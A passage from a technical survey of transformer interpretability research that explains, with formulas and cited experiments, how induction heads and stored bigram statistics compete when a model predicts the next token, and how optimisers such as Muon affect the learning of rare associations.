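Only the name task tests copying from the context, and there the full model already preferred the right name on average, so truncation increased that name's lead instead of correcting a wrong prediction. Truncation did reverse the prediction for Madrid, from "the" to "Spain", but the prompt doesn't contain "Spain", so the model must recall it from its weights. Chen and colleagues count this as reasoning because the answer depends on the subject as well as the last word. In the terms of the bigram task, however, both competing answers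 are stored in the weights. "The" isn't really a mistake here either, since the full model continued with "the north of Spain". Chen and colleagues also note that the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of" gives "Spain" without any truncation.

### What removal costs

A model usually stores an association because it is often right. In the two-layer model, the noise token follows the trigger half the time in training, and the full model's loss on such data is about log 2, or 0.69. Without F_2, the noise token gets a probability of at most 0.02, so the loss rises to at least 1.97. Removing F_2 improves the model only if the context's answer is counted as the correct one.

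A mild truncation in a late layer can increase the loss only slightly. Sharma and colleagues truncated a feed-forward input matrix in GPT-J and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on the training data. Perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0, an increase in loss of about 0.04 per token. Accuracy didn't improve on every task. On HotPotQA, a set of questions with longer answers, it went from 19.6% to 19.5%.

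On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the effect depended on the number of worked examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | One example, full | One example, truncated | Eight examples, full | Eight examples, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 | 66.1 | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 | 73.6 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

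With eight examples, the standard setting, all three models did worse after truncation. Having more examples in the context may already steer the model away from generic continuations, so that deleting components mainly does harm. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Removing the bigram predictions does far more damage. Chang and Bergen deleted the subnetwork that makes them in Pythia 1B, which contains only 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings. The loss rose about as much as when they deleted a somewhat larger subnetwork chosen to preserve the model's predictions as well as possible. Deleting an equally large random subset had almost no effect. Without its bigram subnetwork, the model produced incoherent text that repeated a single common word.

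The location differs too. About 82% of the subnetwork's parameters were in feed-forward layers, which agrees with the small model, but the largest share was in the first feed-forward layer. The helpful truncations were in middle or late layers, and truncating early layers harmed GPT-J's performance. Late truncation therefore probably leaves most of the bigram table intact and removes some later preference for generic words. By then, the vector at the last position also contains information from earlier tokens, so this preference may depend on more than the last word.

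### When a passage contradicts a stored answer

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, studied a more direct conflict in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They collected questions that the model consistently answered wrongly from memory, and supplied a passage with the right answer. They then chose eight feed-forward layers, in the middle and later parts of the network, that were more active when the model's answer contradicted the passage, and set those layers' outputs to zero.

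Weakening feed-forward layers also made answers from the context more likely in this larger model. Averaged over six datasets, scores for agreement with the passage rose from 63.4% to 68.6%, while those for agreement with the stored answer fell from 10.9% to 6.3%.

The evidence that feed-forward layers are special is weaker. Fine-tuning the model to prefer the passage, with all layers left on, gave scores of 69.5% and 7.0%. The same fine-tuning gave 69.5% and 6.2% with feed-forward layers switched off, and 68.4% and 6.8% when Huang and colleagues switched off attention layers instead. The two kinds of layer thus differ by about one percentage point, though the fine-tuning may have hidden a larger difference.

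Switching off the feed-forward layers also made the model less likely to give the right answer when it had no passage. With ten layers off, agreement with the passage dropped sharply, so the model needs some of these layers to use the context.

Other stored material may be mainly in the attention layers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) identified the parameters of Pythia-1B that contributed most to memorising particular training texts. After a very small share of them was removed, the model could recite almost no texts. Most of the removed parameters were in attention layers. Reciting a text requires information from many earlier tokens, which only attention can supply.

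## When the stored bigram outweighs the context

Removing weights can reveal that a stored association was suppressing a copied token, but it doesn't give the point at which one outweighs the other. Wang and Sato derived a formula for that point in a December 2024 paper, which they revised in 2025.

### The logit after a repeated token

They start from the constructed solution of 2023, with relative distances in place of absolute positions, and multiply the induction head's three matrices by constants: τ_1 for W_K^1, τ_2 for W_K^2 and τ_3 for W_O^2. The sequence ends with the token q, and f(v) counts how often v has followed q so far. If τ_1 and τ_2 are large, the logit of v is

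ξ_v ≈ log π_b(v|q) + τ_3 · f(v) / Σ_u f(u).

The first term comes from the feed-forward layer and the second from the induction head. A large τ_1 makes each position attend only to the one before it, so the mark "preceded by q" appears at exactly the positions that follow an earlier q. These positions all get the same score in the second layer, and a large τ_2 leaves almost no attention for any others. With n matches, each gets 1/n of the attention, and v is at f(v) of them, so v gets f(v)/n in total. This fraction is v's *context share*, s(v), and τ_3 determines how many logits a share of 1 adds.

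The formula depends on the proportion of matches, not their number. A token has a share of 1 whether it followed q once out of once or twenty times out of twenty. The positions of the pairs in the sequence don't affect the result either.

The full formula includes one exception. If q is also the first token of the sequence, that position has no predecessor and attends to itself, so the induction head treats it as another position preceded by q and copies q from there. If the only real match is a single v, its share falls from 1 to 1/2.

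For pairs that never occur in training, Wang and Sato set π_b to the small threshold ε. If ε is one in a million, the stored logit is −13.8. The proofs in the paper's appendix instead leave such pairs out of the feed-forward layer, which gives them a stored logit of 0. That is higher than the logit of any successor with a probability below 1, so without a contribution from the context the model would rank a token that has never followed q above those that have, whereas the version with ε behaves like a bigram model.

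### Why the unscaled construction rarely follows the context

With τ_1, τ_2 and τ_3 all equal to 1, the induction head has the right form but almost no effect. Its attention weights sum to 1, so it can add at most 1 to a logit, and in practice it adds far less because the attention is spread over the whole sequence.

In one example, a 30-token sequence ends in q, with v1 after an earlier q at position 10 and v2 after another at position 20. By Wang and Sato's formula for this case, the induction head adds about 0.04 to the logits of both v1 and v2, which multiplies their odds against an absent token by 1.04. Even perfect attention would multiply those odds only by e, about 2.7, but a token with a stored probability of 0.1 needs a factor of 5 to catch up with one at 0.5.

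Position also matters in this weak version. The first layer attends partly to tokens other than the previous one, and this dilution gets worse further into the sequence. But a later pair also benefits, because some of the stray attention falls on the earlier q. If the first pair is at position 10, the later token gets the higher attention score only if it comes within four positions of the first. The effect of position disappears once τ_1 is large.

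### The condition for the context's token to win

Subtracting one logit from another gives the rule for any two candidates. Token v beats token u if

τ_3 · (s(v) − s(u)) > log π_b(u|q) − log π_b(v|q).

The left side is v's lead over u in the context, and the right side is u's lead over v in the stored statistics. Among the tokens that have not followed q in this sequence, only the one with the highest stored probability can be the top prediction, because these tokens differ only in their stored probabilities.

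In the following example, q has occurred four times before, followed three times by v1 and once by v2. It is normal for an ordinary token, or a token in real text, to have more than one successor, but a trigger in the strict sense has only one per sequence. The stored probabilities are 0.001 for v1, 0.2 for v2 and 0.5 for a third token, v3, that has not followed q in this sequence.

- v2 beats v3 if 0.25 τ_3 > log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92, so if τ_3 is above about 3.7.
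- v1 beats v3 if 0.75 τ_3 > log(0.5/0.001) = 6.21, so if τ_3 is above about 8.3.
- v1 beats v2 if 0.5 τ_3 > log(0.2/0.001) = 5.30, so if τ_3 is above about 10.6.

The model therefore predicts v3 for τ_3 below 3.7, v2 from there to 10.6, and v1 above that. To get the probabilities, one multiplies each π_b(v|q) by exp(τ_3 s(v)) and rescales the results to sum to 1:

| τ_3 | v1 (three times in context) | v2 (once) | v3 (never) |
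|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 29% | 44% |
| 7 | 9% | 54% | 23% |
| 12 | 63% | 31% | 4% |

In the middle range, the model predicts a token with moderate support from both the stored bigrams and the context, rather than the favourite of either. Someone who checked only whether this token had appeared after q in the text would conclude that the model was using the context, although three of the four examples had a different token after q. In their noise experiment, Chen and colleagues removed the last feed-forward layer and found that the induction head gave the copied token a lead of roughly 8 logits. At that strength, the prediction here would be v2.

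### When an output shift does harm

After a true trigger, the output token o has a context share of 1 and every other token has 0. The condition then reduces to

τ_3 > log(π_b(u|q) / π_b(o|q)),

where u is the stored favourite. If the favourite has a probability of 0.5, the induction head needs these strengths:

| Stored probability of the output after q | τ_3 needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 |
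| 0.001 | 6.2 |
| Unseen, with ε = 0.000001 | 13.1 |

A model with τ_3 = 5 copies every output whose stored probability is above 0.5 × e^−5, or 0.0034. If the training outputs come from π_b, nearly all of them are above this threshold, so the model rarely fails to copy. If the test outputs are uniform and only 15 of the 65 characters are above the threshold, accuracy after this trigger falls to 23%, even though the attention and the copying associations haven't changed. Switching from uniform outputs to outputs drawn from π_b mostly lowers the strength that copying requires. Bietti and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they exchanged the two output distributions, although in their model some copying associations were also weaker after training on bigram outputs.

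In the formula, the floor that uniform training outputs put under the stored probabilities amounts to a larger ε.

More examples in the context don't correct the error of a model that fails this condition. The share of o is already 1 after its first occurrence, so the model makes the same error at the twentieth trigger as at the second. A second example helps only if the attention is less sharp than the formula assumes.

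A trigger shift can change the outcome even if every association is intact. Suppose the output token has a stored probability of 0.001 after each of two triggers. If the first trigger's most likely successor has a probability of 0.1, copying needs a τ_3 of 4.6. If the second trigger almost always has the same successor, as "q" has "u", copying needs a τ_3 of 6.9. Copying is therefore harder after a new trigger if its usual successor is more predictable, or if the attention matrices have not learned to match that trigger.

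### Whether stored statistics only suppress tokens

Because log π_b is never positive, Wang and Sato conclude that global knowledge "never promotes the output of any specific token" and only suppresses inappropriate ones.

This is true of the logits in the construction but not of the predictions, because the sign of the stored logits is partly a convention. With a vocabulary of 65 tokens, one can add log 65 to every stored logit without changing the model's output. The stored logit of v3 in the example is then log(0.5 × 65), or +3.5, and that of v1 is −2.7, so the feed-forward layer now raises v3 and lowers v1.

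Removing the layer gives a test that doesn't depend on this choice. With τ_3 = 2 and no stored statistics, v3 has a probability of 1.4%, about the same as each of 62 other tokens that never followed q. Adding the stored statistics raises it to 44%, so the layer promotes v3 in the ordinary sense. It also reduces v1 from 6.5% to 0.4%. Lowering some logits more than others always raises some probabilities and reduces others.

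When the model fails to follow the context, v1 can lose because its own stored probability is low or because a competitor's is high. Dividing the first by ten has the same effect on the contest between the two tokens as multiplying the second by ten. The term "suppression" suggests only the first cause, that the model has ruled out an implausible token and would otherwise follow the context. Wang and Sato's argument does establish that the stored statistics don't favor either of two tokens that never followed q in training. Both get log ε, so only the context can separate them.

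### An experiment with conflicting capitals

Wang and Sato tested the formula on words instead of characters. They took capitals and countries from the Google Analogy Dataset, which contains questions such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?" This part of the dataset has 232 different words. The training sequences listed pairs of a capital followed by a country, separated by commas.

Every capital had ten false partners, each between 1% and 10% as frequent as the right country, so that the global bigrams were less than certain. The right country therefore had a probability between 50% and 91%. In each sequence, five capitals were triggers, each with an output drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. The transformer had two layers, 512 dimensions and about 2 million parameters, and was trained for 100,000 iterations.

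The test used 1,000 generated prompts in which one capital A appeared repeatedly, paired with either B1 or B2. Neither pair was a stored bigram. In each prompt, all the B1 pairs came first, then all the B2 pairs, and then a final A. The number of pairs of each kind varied.

The more often B1 had appeared, the more often the model predicted it, and the model's preference switched between B1 and B2 when their counts were nearly equal. This agrees with the formula, in which only the shares matter. It is also some evidence against a strong preference for recent pairs, which would have moved the switching point because B2 always came last.

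Sometimes the model answered from its stored statistics instead of giving either partner. This happened more often when B1 and B2 were equally frequent or when one of them made up almost all the pairs. The formula explains the first case well. With equal counts, each partner's share is 1/2, so it gets only half the copying strength. If the stored lead, log π_b(B|A) − log π_b(B1|A), is between τ_3/2 and τ_3, the model gives the stored country, though it would follow a context that always paired A with the same word.

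Wang and Sato don't calculate this lead, but the training set-up allows a rough estimate. If half of the 232 words are capitals, a given capital is a trigger in about 4% of sequences. Trigger outputs are uniform, so even a word outside the capital's stored bigrams follows it with a probability of about 0.0002 in the training data. The word is therefore about 8 logits below the stored country. For τ_3 = 12, a partner would then need a share of more than two-thirds to win, and the stored country would be the answer when the share is between one-third and two-thirds.

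The rise in stored answers at the other extreme is harder to explain. Wang and Sato show that it can happen when the stored lead over B1 is larger than τ_3 and the lead over B2 is smaller. A prompt of mostly B1 pairs then gets the stored answer, because B2 has too small a share and B1 can't win even with a share of 1. This requires the two partners to have different stored values, whereas both are log ε in the construction. A trained feed-forward layer could well differ from the construction in this way. But a weaker copying association for B1 in W_O^2 would produce the same answers, and the counts don't show which cause is responsible.

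The experiment therefore tests the context term well but the stored term only weakly, since both partners were outside the stored bigrams. The ten false partners would test the stored term better. They are only 10 to 100 times less frequent than the right country, a gap of 2.3 to 4.6 logits instead of about 8, so the formula predicts that they would win with a much smaller share of the context.

### The same contest in large language models

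Capitals are also a common test for full-size models. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The 47,299 prompts paired 218 countries with other countries' capitals, and the paper recorded whether the model gave the true capital or the one in the prompt.

If a fact's frequency in training strengthens its stored logit, the capitals of frequently mentioned countries should be harder to override. This held in 17 of the 31 models, where the correlation between a country's frequency and memorised answers was at least 0.3. In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the correlation was about zero. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on so much text may store even rare capitals strongly, or that the frequency estimates, which come from a general word list, may not match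 its training data.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models on contexts that contradicted their stored answers, under conditions where the stored answer could also influence the output. Each one-unit increase in the log-popularity of a fact reduced the odds of following the context by 31–40%, a change of −0.38 to −0.50 in the log-odds. In Wang and Sato's formula, each one-unit increase in log π_b for the stored answer changes the log-odds by exactly −1. Both effects have the same direction, but popularity measures the stored probability only indirectly, so there is no reason to expect the same slope.

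A model may also follow the context because it has no stored answer to compete with it. GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters almost never named a book's real author when the prompt attributed the book to someone else, but they also named the right author 0% of the time when the prompt contained no conflicting statement. For capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters gave the right answer at least 85% of the time without a conflicting statement, so the context was usually competing with a stored answer.

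Some results don't fit a formula with a fixed copying strength. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of answers taken from the context from 29% to 93%, although the false pair and the final words stayed the same. In other model families, the same kind of filler reduced that share by up to 39 percentage points. Rewording the question changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 points in Qwen3-14B. A large model may still add a stored contribution to a copied one, but the strength of each must depend on the rest of the prompt.

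### When the context is misleading

So far, the context has contained the right answer, but a high τ_3 is a disadvantage when it doesn't. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, showed how easily a prompt can displace a correct stored fact, an effect they call *context hijacking*. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but when the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" comes first, it completes it with "Chicago". The added sentence is true and wouldn't confuse a person.

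The larger LLaMA-2-7B gave the wrong city only after several repetitions of the sentence. A version of Gemma-2B trained to follow instructions answered the simple form of the prompt correctly, but gave the wrong city when the prompt also mentioned that the Chicago river is in Chicago.

Jiang and colleagues then used the 21,919 prompts of CounterFact, each of which has a true and a false answer. They measured how often the model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one. In one version, they put a sentence naming the false answer before each prompt, such as "Do not think of Guam" before "The Eiffel Tower is in". In another, they added a correct denial, such as "The Eiffel Tower is not located in Guam". Both sentences raised the error rate, and repeating them up to five times raised it further.

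The logit formula covers the denial. The prompt ends with "in", and the only earlier "in" was followed by "Guam", so Guam has a context share of 1. Neither term accounts for the word "not". If the stored knowledge gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Guam" 0.0001, Paris leads by 9.0 logits, so a τ_3 of 10 is enough to produce the wrong answer, Guam. The same τ_3 would give the right answer if the earlier sentence had reported a real change that the training data didn't include. No single value of τ_3 works in both cases, because the formula has no term for whether the context is reliable.

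An induction head of this kind can't explain the other results on its own. In "Do not think of Guam", the false answer follows "of", but the prompt ends with "in", so the head has no match to copy from. With such a head, repetition shouldn't matter once the share is 1. Jiang and colleagues also raised the error rate without mentioning the false answer, for example by using "France" when the false answer was "French".

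Part of the effect may be a general increase in the probability of any word in the prompt. According to *When Context Misleads* (2026), Niu and colleagues found in 2025 that this increase occurs even for irrelevant words, and named it contextual entrainment. It would explain "Guam" but not "French".

Jiang and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which the context retrieves the wrong item from memory. In their model task, each token is a string of m bits that represent hidden concepts, and the context contains tokens similar to the answer but never the answer itself. A one-layer transformer can solve this task with uniform attention and a value matrix that associates each answer with its neighbours, the tokens that differ from it in one bit. The logit for an answer is the fraction of context tokens that are its neighbours.

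With three bits, the context 001, 010, 100 retrieves 000, because all three tokens are its neighbours. Adding 001, 010 and two copies of 111 gives the context five neighbours of 000 but six of 011, so the model answers 011, even though the original three tokens remain in the context and 011 does not appear in it. Mixing two contexts also caused errors in trained versions of the model. Jiang and colleagues regard this as only a partial explanation of hijacking, because a single layer can't form the usual induction head and their task ignores word order.

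Jiang and colleagues experimented only on open models, but they point to an example in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. GPT-4 had to give the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, whose first name was "Elvis". It answered "Presley", but Presley's father was not an actor, and the right answer was "Perkins". Jiang and colleagues attribute the mistake to the many clues about music. But "Presley" is also the usual word after "Elvis", so a strong global bigram would have produced the same answer.

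## Unseen and rare tokens in later theory and experiments

Wang and Sato's formula gives every copied token the same strength, τ_3, but a trained output matrix may copy some tokens strongly and hardly copy others, especially those that were rarely or never outputs in training.

### Outputs that never occurred in training

A theoretical analysis from May 2025 studies completely new outputs in a one-layer model, using a version of Chen and colleagues' noise task. Triggers and outputs come from separate sets. Each sequence ends with a trigger q that also appears earlier, followed by an output y in one place and by the noise token # in another. The correct next token is # with probability α and y with probability 1 − α. A noiseless version leaves out #.

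The experiments used sequences of 256 tokens. The vocabulary of 60 tokens consisted of 5 triggers, 4 outputs, and 51 equally frequent filler tokens.

One layer is enough because the input already does the work of the previous-token head. The vector at position s is

x_s = E(z_s) + Ẽ(z_{s−1}),

where E holds the usual token embeddings and Ẽ is a separate set that encodes the token before. All these embeddings are orthogonal. The model has three matrices to learn: W computes the attention scores, V converts what the head reads into logits, and F is the feed-forward matrix. They correspond to W_K^2, W_O^2 and W_F.

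The analysis gives weights that solve the task for a single trigger. V is the identity matrix, so it copies every token in the vocabulary equally well. W gives position s the score

λ ([z_{s−1} = q] − [z_s = #]).

Take the sequence

h e x p e # t e,

with "e" as the trigger. The "x" follows an "e" and gets the score λ. The noise token also follows an "e", but the second bracket cancels its score, and all other positions score 0. The model uses linear attention, which takes the scores themselves as weights, without a softmax. The head therefore adds λ to the logit of "x".

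F takes both the last token and the attention head's output as input. It adds γ to the logit of the noise token, #, because the last token is "e", and another λ because the head's output contains the mark "preceded by e". The logits are λ for "x", λ + γ for # and 0 for everything else. As λ grows, the other tokens' probabilities approach 0, while # stays e^γ times as probable as "x". If γ = log(α/(1 − α)), the probabilities of # and "x" approach α and 1 − α, and the loss approaches the minimum for any predictor, about 0.50 for α = 0.8.

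This works for every α between 0 and 1, whereas Chen and colleagues' theory required α to be at most 0.5. Larger values matter for ordinary text, where a generic pair such as "of the" is often more common than the specific alternative.

The balance between the two answers depends on F's input. If F in this construction received only the last token, the noise token's logit would stay at γ while the logit of "x" grew with λ, so a large λ would suppress the noise token along with the filler. In the experiments, some model variants did not reach the lowest possible loss on noisy data, and in all but one of these, F received only the last token's vector.

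### What the proof guarantees for a new output

The convergence theorem for noisy data trains very little. It estimates γ from how often the noise token was the right answer in M training sequences, and gradient descent then changes only λ, in normalised steps of size η. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss after t steps exceeds the minimum by at most

ε² / (min(α, 1 − α) − ε) + (N − 1) e^{−ηt}, where ε² = log(2/δ) / (2M).

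The first term comes from estimating α from a finite sample. It is about 0.005 for 2,048 sequences, α = 0.8 and 95% confidence. The second term comes from the probability still left on the other tokens, and it shrinks by a constant factor with every step.

Suppose that a test sequence has a new token y′ in place of every y, and that y′ was neither an output nor a trigger in training. The analysis proves that the trained model gives y′ a probability close to 1 − α and the noise token a probability close to α, as it would for a familiar output. This guarantee requires the trigger and the noise token to be the same as in training, so it covers an output shift but not a trigger shift. It also requires the three matrices to keep the form of the construction throughout training.

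The result depends mostly on the second condition. Neither λ nor γ is specific to a particular output, so the calculation for y′ is the same as for y. The copying association for y′ was already in V before training. The theorem therefore proves that training preserves the ability to copy y′, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would learn it.

The experiments suggest that it usually wouldn't. When all three matrices trained freely, none of the models generalised to unseen outputs, and their loss on these outputs kept growing during training. This happened even when F received the attention output, so this input isn't what makes copying general. Restricting V and F but training every entry of W wasn't enough either. Such a model failed on unseen outputs with linear attention and unlimited data, and generalised partly with 2,048 fixed sequences and ReLU attention, which sets negative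 scores to zero. Only the models with all three matrices restricted handled new outputs as well as familiar ones.

The training data probably explain the failure. The four outputs never appear as filler, so a model can find the answer by looking for one of those four tokens, regardless of what came before it. W can learn this shortcut by associating each trigger directly with the four outputs. A token that becomes an output only at test was filler in training, where it appeared in many sequences but was never the answer. A freely trained model would therefore tend to lower its logit, which would explain why the loss kept growing. Bietti and colleagues drew outputs from the whole vocabulary, which removes this shortcut.

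Of the two causes of failure, a missing association is the main one here. The evidence is clearest for the models in which only W was free. On the noisy task, their V copies every token and their F can raise only the noise token, so when they fail to copy y′, they must first have attended to the wrong place.

With softmax attention, the head still copied the token, but only weakly. When V is fixed at the identity, the head can add at most 1 to the copied token's logit, as in Wang and Sato's unscaled construction. The restricted softmax models did about equally well on seen and unseen outputs but never reached the lowest loss.

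The one-layer setting is easier than the original task because the model doesn't have to learn a previous-token head, and the ordinary tokens have no characteristic successors for W_F to store. This leaves the noise token as the only stored competitor. Orthogonal embeddings also limit the vocabulary size, since the two sets for 60 tokens already need about 120 of the 128 dimensions. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. It analyzes a one-layer transformer with random embeddings and a finite training set, on a task where the model must find an informative token in a sequence and map it to its answer.

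### Why a narrow memory learns common pairs first

Once embeddings overlap, frequent pairs can interfere with rare ones. Suppose a matrix has to store one partner for each of many tokens, and the frequency of the pair with rank i is proportional to i^−β. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow such a power law, known as Zipf's law. As with W_F, the first step of gradient descent from zero gives each pair a strength roughly proportional to its frequency:

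W = η Σ_i p_i v_i u_i^T,

where u_i and v_i are the input and output embeddings of pair i and p_i is its frequency.

For β = 1.5, the most common pair makes up about 38% of the data and the 20th about 0.43%. Looking up the 20th token gives its correct partner a score of about 0.0043η. With the typical overlap of 0.088 in 128 dimensions, the partner of the most common token gets 0.38 × 0.088η, or about 0.034η, with a random sign. Half of the time, this wrong score is positive and typically several times as large as the correct one. Other common pairs add further errors. By this estimate, a pair needs a frequency of about 3.4% for its correct score to match the typical error from the most common pair, and only the first five pairs reach that frequency.

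Vivien Cabannes and colleagues developed this account of frequency and limited width, and Bietti and colleagues cite this work for the effect of frequency on association strength. According to the summary in *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), the first paper by Cabannes and colleagues (2023) derives how the accuracy of such memories grows with the number of samples and parameters. Their 2024 paper analyzes gradient descent on a single memory and shows how token frequencies and correlated embeddings affect learning and interference.

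*A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes the 2023 model in more detail. The width d acts as the memory's capacity, and each pair has a weight that determines how quickly the memory learns it. Giving equal weight to every pair seen at least once achieved the best error rate possible with random embeddings. The error then falls as d^−(β−1), so for β = 1.5, halving it requires four times the width. Ordinary gradient descent starts far from equal weighting because it weights pairs by frequency.

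Both papers by Cabannes and colleagues studied memories in which the number of possible outputs stays fixed as the width grows. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* compares this with a classification problem. An induction head must distinguish as many outputs as there are tokens in the vocabulary, so the exact rates may not apply to it, although the interference works the same way.

A matrix can fail to store a rare pair even when it has enough capacity. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that an associative memory can store a number of pairs on the order of its parameter count, up to logarithmic factors, which is roughly d² for a matrix of width d. The one-step memory above recovers about five pairs with 16,384 parameters, so its limit comes from how it was trained.

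*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) makes the same distinction for tables of next-token probabilities. Its model has a fixed random embedding of limited width and Zipfian token frequencies. This setup separates what the model can't represent from the effects of limited data and incomplete training. W_F has such limits too when the vocabulary is much larger than the width. Its row for a rare trigger may then be inaccurate, so the trigger could have both a weak match in W_K^2 and an unreliable bigram prediction competing with the copied token.

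### A spectral optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (Kim, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, an optimiser recently used to train large language models.

Muon uses the singular value decomposition, which LASER applies to weight matrices, to split the gradient into components of different strengths. Gradient descent takes a large step along the strong components, which mostly reflect the frequent pairs, and a tiny step along the weak ones. Muon keeps all the components but sets their strengths to 1, so the weights move equally far in every direction. In practice, it approximates this result with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which takes less computation than the decomposition. Such optimisers are called spectral because the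 strengths of the components form the matrix's spectrum.

With orthogonal embeddings, each component of the gradient is a single pair. One step of Muon would then store all the pairs with equal strength, but a matrix of width d can store only d pairs this way. Kim and colleagues studied random embeddings, with many more pairs than dimensions. Each component then mixes several pairs, and amplifying the weak components mostly helps the rarer pairs.

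A pair counts as recovered if the right output gets the highest score, the same criterion as in the memory recall probe. For β above 1 and unlimited data, and ignoring logarithmic factors, one step of gradient descent recovers roughly the d^(1/(2β)) most frequent pairs. One step of Muon recovers roughly d^(1 + 1/(2β)), which is d times as many. For β = 1.5 the exponents are 1/3 and 4/3, so doubling the width d increases the number of recovered pairs by about 26% for gradient descent and about 150% for Muon. Simulations with 100,000 pairs gave exponents close to the predicted ones.

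The difference is largest at the start of training. Once the matrix has learned a common pair, that pair almost disappears from the gradient and no longer hides the next most frequent ones. Kim and colleagues derived how many pairs each method can recover after several steps. For β = 1.5, the number grows as d raised to these powers:

| Steps | Gradient descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
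| 2 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.80 |

Gradient descent is three steps behind here, but both methods eventually approach d², so the rare pairs are only delayed. To keep this pace, however, gradient descent needs a step size that grows during training, and Kim and colleagues found this numerically unstable. Their derivation treats every pair as either fully learned or not learned at all. Simulations of Muon without this simplification mostly matched the predicted exponents but deviated more for small β and many steps.

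No optimiser can learn a pair that doesn't appear in its training data. In a batch of B examples, a pair whose frequency is well below 1/B will probably not appear, which limits both gradient descent and Muon to roughly the B^(1/β) most common pairs. The two perform alike for small batches, but in the one-step theory gradient descent stops benefiting from larger batches at a size of about √d, whereas Muon continues to benefit up to about d^(β + 1/2).

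The theorem also assumes random embeddings that spread evenly in all directions. Under this assumption, Muon's first step recovers as many pairs as one step of Newton's method, which uses second derivatives of the loss and requires much more computation. When Kim and colleagues made the input embeddings uneven, Muon performed worse than Newton's method. Trained embeddings can be uneven too, so the exact exponents may not hold for a full transformer.

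This memory fails to recall a rare pair correctly when the stored traces of frequent pairs outweigh its own. The rare pair still counts as a missing association in the sense used for the induction head, because the matrix returns the wrong partner. The failure doesn't involve a separate store of bigrams, and removing W_F wouldn't fix it.

### Training on skewed frequencies and testing on uniform ones

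Kim and colleagues also tested the optimisers on two-layer transformers, using a variant of the 2023 task. Triggers and outputs came from two separate vocabularies of equal size. Each 24-token sequence contained two trigger-output pairs, each appearing twice. The remaining positions held tokens drawn uniformly from the output vocabulary. The training loss covered only the second occurrence of each output, which the model can predict by copying.

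Triggers and outputs followed power laws in training and uniform distributions in the test. No token was new in the test, but tokens that were rare in training became as frequent as common ones. This change is milder than the unseen outputs in the 2025 analysis, and it affects both triggers and outputs.

Accuracy on the training distribution can hide the problem. For example, with 100 possible outputs and β = 1.5, the ten most common outputs make up about 83% of the draws. A model that can copy only these ten gets about 83% on data like its training data but 10% on the uniform test.

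The transformers had one attention head per layer, and some had feed-forward layers. Kim and colleagues trained them with Muon, stochastic gradient descent, or AdamW. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, scales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. In the Muon runs, they still used AdamW for the input and output embeddings.

Muon had the highest accuracy on both the skewed and the uniform data at every model width they compared, after both 128 and 1,024 training steps. To find out which kind of skew mattered, they then varied one distribution at a time and kept the others uniform. When the training triggers and outputs were both uniform, Muon and AdamW had about the same test accuracy. As either the triggers or the outputs became more skewed, accuracy fell sharply with AdamW and much less with Muon.

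Because the words and the task stayed the same, the drop must come from how often each token appeared in training. The choice of optimiser could prevent most of the drop, so the model had enough capacity for the rare tokens. Kim and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each width and degree of skew to maximise each optimiser's accuracy on the uniform test. This makes the comparison fair to all three optimisers, but someone who tunes a model only on its skewed training data might see lower test accuracy.

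Muon reached near-perfect accuracy at a smaller batch size than the other two optimisers, whereas the one-step theory predicts an advantage at large batches. Kim and colleagues attribute this mismatch to differences in the task and the optimisers, and think the number of tokens seen was probably not the main limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the general idea that Muon amplifies rare associations than for the predicted growth rates.

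Kim and colleagues also ran a memory recall probe on the second layer's value matrix, which plays the role of W_O^2. They used transformers without feed-forward layers for this test, because feed-forward layers could have stored some of the same associations. Muon again did best. The models thus fail on rare outputs at least partly because the associations for copying them are missing. For rare triggers, the failure is probably in the attention matrix that matches the trigger, but Kim and colleagues report no recall score for that matrix.

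In the models trained on skewed outputs, errors on rare outputs could also occur because a stored preference outweighs the induction head. In these sequences a trigger has no usual successor, so there is no bigram such as "qu" to compete with copying. But some outputs are more common than others after every trigger, and a model can store that preference. With 100 outputs and β = 1.5, the most common output is 1,000 times as frequent as the rarest, a difference of 6.9 logits. An induction head that correctly copies the rarest output but adds less than this to its logit would be outweighed by the stored preference. The accuracies don't distinguish this effect from missing associations.

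Kim and colleagues' experiment separates two explanations for the drop in accuracy when the outputs changed in the 2023 experiment. Outputs drawn from the Shakespeare bigrams were often predictable from the trigger, and some characters were also rarely outputs. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the outputs don't depend on the trigger, and accuracy still falls when some of them are rare in training. Rarity alone can therefore cause part of the drop. How much of the 2023 drop it explains is unknown, because Kim and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on outputs that depend on the trigger.

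## When the trigger appears at a new position

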